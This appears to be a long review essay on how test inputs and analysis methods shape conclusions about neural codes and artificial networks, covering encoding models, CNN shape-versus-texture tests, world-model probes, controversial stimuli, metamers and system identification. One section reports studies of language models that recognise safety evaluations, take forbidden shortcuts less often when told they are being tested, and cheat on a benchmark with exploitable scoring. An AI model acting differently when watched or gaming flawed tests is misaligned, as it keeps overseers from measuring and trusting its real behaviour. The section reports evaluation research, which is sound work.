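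Hays and Soto, in *Leveraging Psychophysics to Infer the Mechanisms of Encoding Change in Vision*, tested the fixed-model approach under nearly ideal conditions. They fitted weights to 20,000 simulated trials, changed the neural code in eight different ways and applied the original weights to the new responses. No pattern of changes in the resulting curve was unique to one cause. Increases in neural gain (the strength of the neurons' responses) always made the curve taller, but so did shifting the neurons' preferences towards the stimulus. The curve narrowed when all the neurons' tuning narrowed, but also when their preferences shifted away from the stimulus.

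Hays and Soto also compared the recovered curves with the simulated population's true responses. The method captured changes caused by gain almost perfectly, with an average squared correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. When the neurons preferring other orientations became less responsive, the average was 0.68, and as low as 0.37 in some versions. A fixed model makes comparisons fairer, but the recovered curve can still misrepresent what changed in the population.

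### Estimating the stimulus instead

Gardner and Liu recommend a method that Ruben van Bergen and colleagues introduced in 2015. It uses the same channels and weights but estimates the probability of each possible stimulus instead of the channel responses. The analyst first fits the weights, then uses the remaining errors to estimate the noise, meaning how much each voxel varies and how much the voxels vary together. For each possible orientation, the model predicts a pattern of voxel responses. The analyst uses this prediction and the noise estimate to calculate how probable the observed pattern would be if that orientation had been shown. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule, usually assuming that all orientations were equally likely beforehand, to get a probability for each orientation, called the posterior.

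For example, the voxel in the table should respond 2 to vertical stripes, 1.5 to each diagonal and 1 to horizontal stripes. Suppose it responds 2 on a new trial, and its noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The relative probabilities of this response are

- vertical: e⁰ = 1
- each diagonal: e^(−0.5) = 0.61
- horizontal: e^(−2) = 0.14.

Dividing each by the total gives a posterior of 43 per cent for vertical, 26 per cent for each diagonal and 6 per cent for horizontal. This posterior has a single peak, at the true orientation. Two-peaked channels give the same answer because they predict the same voxel responses. Gardner and Liu found a single peak at the true orientation when they applied this method to the data that had produced a two-peaked curve.

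A posterior can still have two peaks if the data are ambiguous. If this voxel responds 1.5, the two diagonals are equally likely, and only data from other voxels can show which one the person saw.

The choice of channels can also affect the posterior through the noise estimate. Van Bergen's method assumes that the noise in the channels themselves is independent and equally strong in each channel. That assumption can't generally hold both for the original channels and for weighted sums of them. Sprague and colleagues warned in 2019 that changing the channels without adjusting the noise estimate can greatly change decoding accuracy. If the analyst transforms the channel noise along with the channels, the predicted voxel noise stays the same and so does the posterior.

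The posterior also becomes wider when the noise increases. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 1, the probability of vertical falls from 43 to 30 per cent. A measure of uncertainty about the stimulus should behave this way, but an analyst can't tell from a wider posterior whether the neurons' tuning became broader or their signals weaker, whether the brain uses the information, or whether the information comes from orientation tuning or from an effect of the stimulus such as vignetting.

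Sprague and colleagues still see uses for the channel responses, such as learning how channels that prefer other orientations respond, or separating the responses to two stimuli shown together. The Bayesian method can handle two stimuli only if the analyst specifies how the responses to them and the noise combine.

### Current practice

Many recent experiments follow the advice to use a fixed model. Thayer and Sprague (2025), in *Attention Modulates Stimulus Representations in Neural Feature Dimension Maps*, fitted weights for 37 spatial channels while ten volunteers watched flickering checkerboards. They then used the same weights when the volunteers attended to the colour or motion of a patch of dots, or to a cross in the centre of the screen. In colour-selective areas, average activity did not differ reliably between attending to colour and to motion, but the reconstructed map showed more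 activity at the dots' location when people attended to colour. This is a comparison between conditions, so it doesn't depend on treating the shape of the curve as neural tuning.

Other experimenters balance the training data. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* (2025) fitted one model to trials from all conditions and used separate models as a control. *Past and present goals are represented concurrently during visual search* (2026) used equal numbers of trials from each condition. It calls the recovered curves "channel tuning functions", which readers could confuse with neural tuning. *Rhythmic sampling of multiple decision alternatives in the human brain* (2026) refers to abstract "information channels" instead.

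Some researchers still use decoding results to test theories about neural tuning. *Multimodal evidence challenges the effectiveness of probabilistic cueing for establishing sensory expectations* (2025) treats higher decoding accuracy as a sign of more precise representations, and uses it to test whether expectations sharpen or dampen neural responses. But accuracy can also rise because the signal is stronger, so it is weak evidence about tuning. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, using the spread of the posterior to measure how precisely the brain represents the size of a payoff on each trial.

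Harrison, Bays and Rideaux (2023), in *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*, tried to resolve the ambiguity by simulating rival neural codes. In one, neurons that prefer horizontal or vertical orientations have narrower tuning, and in another these neurons are more numerous. They generated artificial EEG data from each code, passed the data through the same inverted model as the real recordings and compared the results. They concluded that the visual cortex over-represents horizontal orientations.

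This procedure doesn't require the assumed channels to be correct, because the same channels process the real and simulated data. But it can only compare codes that the researchers simulate. *Model mimicry limits conclusions about neural tuning and can mistakenly imply unlikely priors* (Wolff and Rademaker, 2025) criticised the inference and offered another explanation for the results. A summary from their institute, *Model mimicry in brain research* (Ernst Strüngmann Institute, 2025), explains that many different neural effects can produce identical EEG patterns. Rideaux, Bays and Harrison stood by their conclusion in a published reply and added recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to support it. Those recordings can distinguish between the explanations only if the rival codes predict different magnetic signals.

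## How the choice of test inputs decides what a network seems to have learned

A photograph of a cat usually shows both the cat's outline and its fur. If one network recognises cats by outline and another by fur, both will label ordinary photographs correctly, and a tester needs unusual images to tell them apart. Two research teams made such images in different ways and reached opposite conclusions about the same type of network.

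### Images with conflicting cues

Both teams studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Researchers often train them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A common view is that CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested that view against the alternative that CNNs rely mainly on textures, such as fur.

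The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories and 48 images of textures. It used only images that all four networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which redraws one image in the texture of another, then produced 1,280 hybrids, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Volunteers saw each hybrid for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

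The shape score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent, while the networks scored 42.9 (AlexNet), 31.2 (GoogLeNet), 22.1 (ResNet-50) and 17.2 (VGG-16). The score excludes answers that match neither cue, which were common because many hybrids were hard for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs classify images in fundamentally different ways. They also showed that the architecture does not force a CNN to use texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped predict the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape score of 81 per cent.

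Another experiment suggests why ordinary ImageNet training favours texture. A network modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right category among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures instead, the figure was only 10 per cent. A network can therefore classify most of ImageNet from small details, without learning how they fit together.

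### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the hybrids. The texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer could have come from either. The texture usually filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture category a larger share of the picture. The volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

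Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up what they call local shape, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty volunteers chose from a list of category names instead of icons.

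The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP ViT is a transformer that learned to match pictures with captions.

| | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
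| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The large difference between the two versions of ResNet-50 shows that much of this reliance comes from how researchers train the network.

The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it appears in the table, because the changes to the photographs were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape information, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52 per cent of the texture. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. Burgert and colleagues also chose mostly photographs that a trained ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such photographs may contain several strong cues, which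 would make it easier for a network to classify them when one cue is removed.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes weaken features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only colour. This supports their conclusion, but the test relies on the same imperfect ways of removing each cue.

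The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the edges of those bottles as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies on small details and makes limited use of their overall arrangement.

### What each test can distinguish

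Suppose a network scores each category by adding 1 × the evidence from shape to 1.1 × the evidence from texture, and picks the category with the highest score. For a cat with an elephant's skin, "cat" gets 1 and "elephant" gets 1.1. The network picks the texture category for every such hybrid, so its shape score is zero and it seems to ignore shape. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 1 and every other category gets 0, so the network picks "cat" using shape alone.

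| Weights for shape and texture | Cat with elephant skin | Cat without texture | Cat without shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | elephant | cat | cat |
| 1.1 and 1 | cat | cat | cat |
| 0 and 1 | elephant | a guess | cat |

Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, using hybrid images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. This test cannot distinguish a network that slightly favours texture from one that ignores shape. Burgert and colleagues measured how well a network performs when one cue is weak. Removing texture does separate those two kinds of network, but it cannot distinguish a slight preference for texture from a slight preference for shape. A CNN could therefore favour texture in the first test and still do well without it in the second.

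Hybrids of graded strength could separate all three networks in the table. If we weaken the elephant skin to 90 per cent, the network with weights of 1 and 1.1 scores "elephant" at only 0.99 and switches to "cat", while the network that ignores shape still answers "elephant".

The result also depends on the training images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial or satellite images were the most sensitive to losing texture. A single test on everyday photographs therefore cannot show what CNNs in general rely on.

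### Legal routes on an incoherent map

A network that continues sequences correctly may have learned the rules that produced them, often called a world model, or shortcuts that work for typical sequences. Researchers have often tested for a world model by checking whether each predicted next step was legal.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how easily a network can pass that test. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. It can then contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001 possible heights, and only one of these blocks a move. If we consider all combinations of heights, the share with no full column is

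(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

A program that picks columns at random, without using the board state, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Their own tests use longer continuations, following the Myhill-Nerode theorem's definition of equivalent histories. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations legal after one but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1 per cent.

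Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to three transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and the third on random walks.

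All three models looked excellent on the usual test. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The models did worse on the new tests.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same continuations after equivalent histories | Distinguishing continuations found |
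|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, lengths varied | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The models trained on shortest routes may have scored low partly because their training routes never included a legal turn that led away from the destination. This could lead them to give such turns a low probability even if they had learned that the streets existed. The same explanation does not apply to the random-walk model, which was trained on many kinds of legal turn but still allowed different continuations for half the pairs of equivalent histories.

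Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program added false streets only when real ones could not account for a route. The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have had to pass above others. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

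The faulty maps mattered when the models had to handle detours. The experimenters replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1 per cent of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 8 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when 75 per cent of its turns were replaced.

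Two models of the board game Othello also scored similarly on the usual tests. The one trained on artificial games did well on tests of compression and distinction, but the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as it was given unexpected moves. Expert players avoid many legal positions, so their games contain less evidence about the rules.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements left the same seating arrangements possible, it allowed the same further statements after both only 21 per cent of the time. The best score was 53 per cent, for the largest Qwen 1.5 model, although Vafa and colleagues write in the text of the paper that every model scored below 40 per cent. These models are several generations old, so we can't infer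 from their scores how current ones would do.

### How a model extends a new lesson

A researcher can also train a model on something new and see how its answers to other inputs change. The linear unit that learned one fact about the number 3 gave different answers for 2 and 4 depending on which numbers its code represented as similar. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this method to test whether a model groups inputs by their true state. They call the test an inductive bias probe, although it uses only the model's answers and not its internal activations.

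One experiment used a track with five positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each symbol means a step right (R), a step left (L) or no move. The sequences "R" and "RRL" both end at position 2. The experimenters labelled each position 0 or 1 at random, trained a model further on a few labelled sequences and tested it on others. They repeated this with new random labels. If the model uses position to generalise from those few sequences to others, it should give "R" and "RRL" the same label every time.

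Vafa and colleagues scored models on how consistently they gave matching answers for the same state, with 1 as a perfect score. On the track, an LSTM (a network that reads sequences one symbol at a time) scored 0.46 with random starting weights and 0.78 after it learned to predict the sequences. A transformer improved from 0.27 to 0.48. In Othello, however, the transformer's score barely changed after it learned to predict moves, going from 0.71 to 0.70. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

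The models seemed to group boards by their legal next moves, which can be the same even when the pieces differ. When the experimenters trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Predicting the next move requires knowing only which moves are legal on the current board, though later moves can depend on the pieces the model got wrong.

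The best-known experiment concerned planets. A transformer learned from ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in new orbits. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. They used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, and it found a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

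A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, but comparing the transformer with it may be unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because doubling the mass doubles both the gravitational force on the planet and the force needed for the same acceleration. The sun's wobble could in principle reveal the mass, but Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005 times the Earth-sun distance, and the transformer received positions rounded to about 0.014 times that distance. It might therefore be impossible to work out the planet's mass, and so the force, from such data.

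This problem cannot explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas did not include the distance between the planet and the sun, which is visible in the data.

How a model generalizes depends on how its inputs are encoded and how it is trained, as well as on its hidden representation. The planetary results therefore show that the transformer, when trained further in this way, did not behave as if it used Newton's law, but something like that law might still be recoverable from its hidden states.

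### Inputs on which models disagree

Ordinary test images are an inefficient way to compare good models. If two models each recognise 99 per cent of handwritten digits, they give different answers to at most 2 per cent of them. A researcher who wants to know which is more like a person would learn almost nothing from the other 98 per cent.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed a more efficient method in *Controversial stimuli* (2019). A program starts with an image of random noise and changes it in small steps until two models confidently classify it differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. The researchers then ask people what they see. Any answer counts against at least one of the models, because it cannot agree with both.

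The two formulas for "exclusive or" show how the search works. At (0.9, 0.1), |x₁ − x₂| gives 0.8 and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives 0.82, a difference of 0.02. If a program starts there and repeatedly changes the inputs to increase the difference, it ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the formulas give 0 and 0.5. This is the most informative point in the square, and finding it doesn't require knowing which formula is right.

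Controversial images have an advantage over adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A researcher has to assume what the right answer is to make an adversarial example, but needs only two models that disagree to make a controversial image, because people supply the answer afterwards.

*Controversial stimuli* compared how well networks with several architectures predicted people's judgements of handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. People rated how likely it was that each category was present in an image. The best network for digits recognised an image by working out how well it could generate a similar one. The best network for photographs combined ordinary classification with a model of which images are likely to occur. Both predicted the ratings better than networks trained only to label images, but no network fully accounted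 for people's judgements.

The method ranks only the models that researchers include. It also can't separate models that agree on every possible input, such as the plain and mixing networks. Since the images are usually unlike anything in training, the model that best matches people on them may not match them best on ordinary photographs.

In 2023, Golan, Kriegeskorte and two colleagues used the same idea to compare nine language models. They wrote or selected pairs of sentences that two models ranked differently by how likely each sentence was to occur, and asked people to choose the likelier one. GPT-2 matched people's choices most often, but the pairs also exposed clear failures in it. Because the comparison included much simpler models that predict each word from the few words before it, a model could rank well without processing language as people do.

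### Model metamers

Researchers can also look for inputs that a model treats as the same and test whether people do too. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. The classic example, from colour science, is lights with different spectra that look the same colour.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied this idea to models of vision and hearing. They chose a natural image or sound x and a stage of the model, and let h(x) be the model's activity at that stage. Starting from noise, a program then adjusted a second stimulus x′ until

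h(x′) ≈ h(x).

Everything after that stage depends only on this activity, so the model gives the two stimuli nearly the same label. If people can't recognise the new stimulus, the model has discarded differences that matter to people.

Whether two inputs are metamers, meaning that they produce the same response, depends on the stage of the network at which the responses are compared. A network that stores only the sum of two numbers has the same hidden state for (3, 1) and (4, 0), so these inputs are metamers at its hidden layer. The plain adding network stores both numbers, so the inputs are metamers only at its output. Researchers therefore need access to a model's internal states to make the stimuli, but they need only people's answers to compare them with the model.

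People could not recognise the metamers from the later stages of many models at all, whether the models were trained with or without labels. Some changes to the models, including training on images altered to mislead the network, made the metamers easier to recognise, but none removed the difference between the models and people.

Other models also often failed to recognise the same metamers. The better other models recognised a model's metamers, the better people tended to recognise them. Feather and colleagues inferred that each model ignores some differences for reasons peculiar to that model, in addition to the differences it must ignore to do its task. A model's success on standard comparisons with brain activity did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. Those comparisons generally use natural stimuli, which may never include the differences that the model has learned to ignore.

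Model metamers can reveal only differences that a model discards and people keep. To find differences that people discard and the model keeps, researchers need pairs of stimuli that look the same to people. *MAME* describes a way to search for these pairs by using people's responses to choose the next stimuli.

### Models that recognise a test

A test input can also contain signs that it is a test. Developers put language models in artificial situations to find out, for example, whether a model will cheat or ignore a restriction. If the model recognises the situation as a test and behaves differently because of this, its behaviour may not extend to ordinary use, and adding more situations of the same kind does not help.

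Current models often raise the possibility of a test themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). This does not show that the model believed it was being tested, and even that belief would not show that it changed its behaviour.

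Anthropic's own measurement is closer to that last question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge model scored them. The judge rated 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models, as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But cheema points out that we can learn little from these figures about how the choices changed, or by how much. A model might behave better, worse or just more cautiously.

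*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models also went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The findings came from the lab Neo Research, which tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

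A researcher can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing only the signs that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment of this kind, which used a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut and added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57 per cent of attempts without the line and 53 per cent with it.

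Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other artificial situations in the same set, but it cheated on a programming task from an ordinary benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws. A low rate of cheating in obvious traps may therefore underestimate the rate elsewhere, though this comparison involves only one ordinary task.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference. Performance moved in one direction when they gave the correct objective and in the opposite direction when they gave a wrong one. These findings may well agree with the Fable 5.2 result despite the apparent conflict, because the line given to Fable 5.2 also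 named what the benchmark measured, namely behaviour.

Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although we might have expected them to behave better when they suspected that someone was checking. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent might ignore a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence, when the test actually measures whether it respects warnings. The real and test decisions were not identical, so other differences could explain part of the gap. The experiment in which they changed only the stated objective is stronger evidence.

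Researchers could rely on the cases in which a model does not mention a test, but few may remain. Suppose a developer runs 500 cases and finds no bad behaviour. If the cases represent ordinary use, the true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.6 per cent, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. If the model mentions a test in 96 per cent of cases, only 20 are left, and the same calculation shows only that the rate is probably below about 14 per cent.

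Even in some of those 20 cases, the model may have recognised the test without writing that down. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model's not mentioning a test is becoming weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

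Developers can also study behaviour outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, as well as simulating deployment. With records of real use, developers do not need to simulate it convincingly, but the records cover only situations that have already come up, and the most dangerous ones may be too rare to appear.

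## Tests of inference methods on systems whose structure is known

Researchers can check a method for inferring structure by trying it on a system whose structure they already know. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Another team had mapped its connections under a microscope and written a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as behaviours and studied the chip as neuroscientists study a brain.

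Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 transistors each mattered for only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, but an analyst might have concluded from the results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". A few transistors also switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these transistors were not directly related to brightness. More data would not have helped, because they could already record every transistor.

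Jonas and Kording judged their results against an engineer's understanding of the chip, which is hard to turn into a score. Later studies addressed narrower questions whose answers are clearly right or wrong.

### Finding one network among six

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks as models of the visual cortex by how closely each network's activity matches brain recordings. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether such a ranking would pick out the right network if it were on the list. They used six image-recognition networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, CORnet-S is recurrent (it has feedback connections), ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between combining information across parts of the image and across features.

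Each of the six networks served in turn as the target, standing in for the brain, and all six were tested on how well they matched it. The candidate with the correct architecture had been trained on the same images as the target but from different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where the candidate and the target were identical. Han and colleagues recorded 3,000 units from each layer of the target, without noise, which gave them much more information than a stimulus-response probe provides.

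The first of their two scores uses linear regression. For each target unit, the analyst looks for weights β that turn the activity X in one layer of the candidate into the unit's responses y. The best weights minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The analyst then uses these weights to predict the unit's responses to new images and correlates the predictions with the actual responses. The score is the median correlation across the target units, using whichever layer of the candidate does best.

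The second score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares representational geometry without fitting any weights. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the candidate's activity for images i and j, after subtracting each unit's average activity, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the target. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. CKA is 1 if one table of dot products is a positive multiple of the other.

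The three adding networks show which differences each score does not detect. Suppose the inputs are the four pairs of 0s and 1s. Weighted sums of the hidden units in any one network can reproduce the hidden units in the others exactly, so linear regression without a penalty gives every pair of networks a score of 1. CKA gives 1 for the plain and mixing networks, which have the same relative distances, but 0.78 for the plain and stretched networks.

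To measure how well a score singles out the correct architecture, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (correct candidate's score − mean score of the wrong ones) / (correct candidate's score + mean score of the wrong ones).

If the correct candidate scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. Because the index uses an average, it can be positive even when a wrong candidate scores highest. For example, if the correct candidate scores 0.8 and the five wrong ones score 0.85, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the index is 0.17.

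### Wrong identifications

With 3,200 images of synthetic objects as stimuli, linear regression ranked the correct architecture first for most target layers, but it ranked a wrong candidate first for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case the target was ResNet18 and the method ranked CORnet-S, a recurrent network, first. A neuroscientist who trusted that ranking would have wrongly concluded that the target had feedback connections. Other researchers have argued that ResNets are essentially recurrent networks if their layers share weights, but the layers of this ResNet do not share weights.

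This mistake is relevant to a 2019 neuroscience study, cited by Han and colleagues, that argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better.

CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, though some wrong candidates came close. The margin was wider when Han and colleagues used every unit in the target layer instead of 3,000. Single-neuron recordings usually cover only a few hundred neurons.

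In a harder test, Han and colleagues left the target's exact architecture off the list of candidates. This is closer to real research, because nobody expects a candidate to match the brain in every detail. Neuroscientists are more likely to ask whether the brain works more like, say, a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. CKA showed no significant difference between the two groups for 15 of the target layers, and regression showed none for 10. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks often overlapped, so a researcher who tested only a few networks could have reached the wrong conclusion.

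They also compared networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. In three of the four visual areas, the scores of very different architectures had a standard deviation of less than 0.03. AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. We would therefore expect this score if the brain were an AlexNet, but other architectures score about the same, so the score cannot show which of them the brain resembles.

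### Changing the images

Han and colleagues repeated the test with other stimulus sets: 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, 3,000 pictures from the web, and 135 images of textures and noise. The textures and noise gave the lowest identifiability index for every target, even in early layers, although a widely used benchmark relies on these images to compare models of early visual areas. The web pictures gave an index at least as high as the ImageNet photographs did, even though all the targets had been trained on ImageNet. An experimenter therefore does not need to know exactly which images a system learned from.

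The set of textures and noise was less than a twentieth the size of the others, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of image from the effect of the number of images. A small set also limits the measured dimensionality of the responses, which makes differences between networks harder to detect.

Han and colleagues recommend more natural images for general comparisons, but they also suggest designing stimuli to answer particular questions. To test whether a network's connections are local, for instance, an experimenter could change one part of an image and check whether this alters the response to a distant part.

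### Flexible fitting with noisy answers

Behavioural experiments provide much less information than recordings of hidden units, and people's answers vary. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether researchers could still find the right model under these conditions. They used an existing dataset in which people looked at three photographs and picked the odd one out. A model predicts these choices from the similarity S of each pair of photographs, which is the dot product of their hidden states. The probability of picking a is

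exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)),

so people are likely to pick a when b and c are similar. The constant T sets how much the choices vary.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices by learning a linear transformation of each model's hidden features, which made the predictions much more accurate. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial choices that were as inconsistent as people's. Finally, they compared how well all 20 models predicted these artificial choices, after relearning each model's transformation from scratch.

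The model that had generated the choices won less than half the time with 100,000 trials, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. Picking a model at random would be right 5 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic. In particular, a version of CLIP often won on data that other models had generated.

A model can lose on its own data because it has to relearn the remixing from a limited number of noisy choices. Models that had needed a large change in geometry to match people's judgements tended to do badly when they had to learn that change again. A rival whose geometry was already close to people's could then outperform them.

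Avitan and Golan found that restricting the remixing made the right model easier to recover but made all the models worse at predicting real human choices. A researcher who picks the method of analysis that best predicts those choices will therefore tend to pick one that is bad at telling models apart.

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when comparing the hidden states of 35 vision models directly. It tested how well each similarity score separated families of models, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Separation was measured by d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by a typical standard deviation.

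| Score | What it allows when matching two networks | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances | No fitting | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | Pairing units with similar units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation and reflection | 3.03 |
| Linear prediction | Any weighted sums | 2.02 |

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), the same team reported a d′ of 3.91 for CKA. They acknowledge that this test assumes different families should have different representations, which may not always be true.

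Han and colleagues compared networks after ordinary training, while Braun and colleagues deliberately chose or varied the weights. This difference may explain why Han's results seem to conflict with Braun's finding that networks can compute the same function with almost any geometry. If training tends to give an architecture a similar geometry each time, researchers can use a strict score to identify the architecture. The score would be less reliable for a system with an unknown training history.

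### The true circuit without its input

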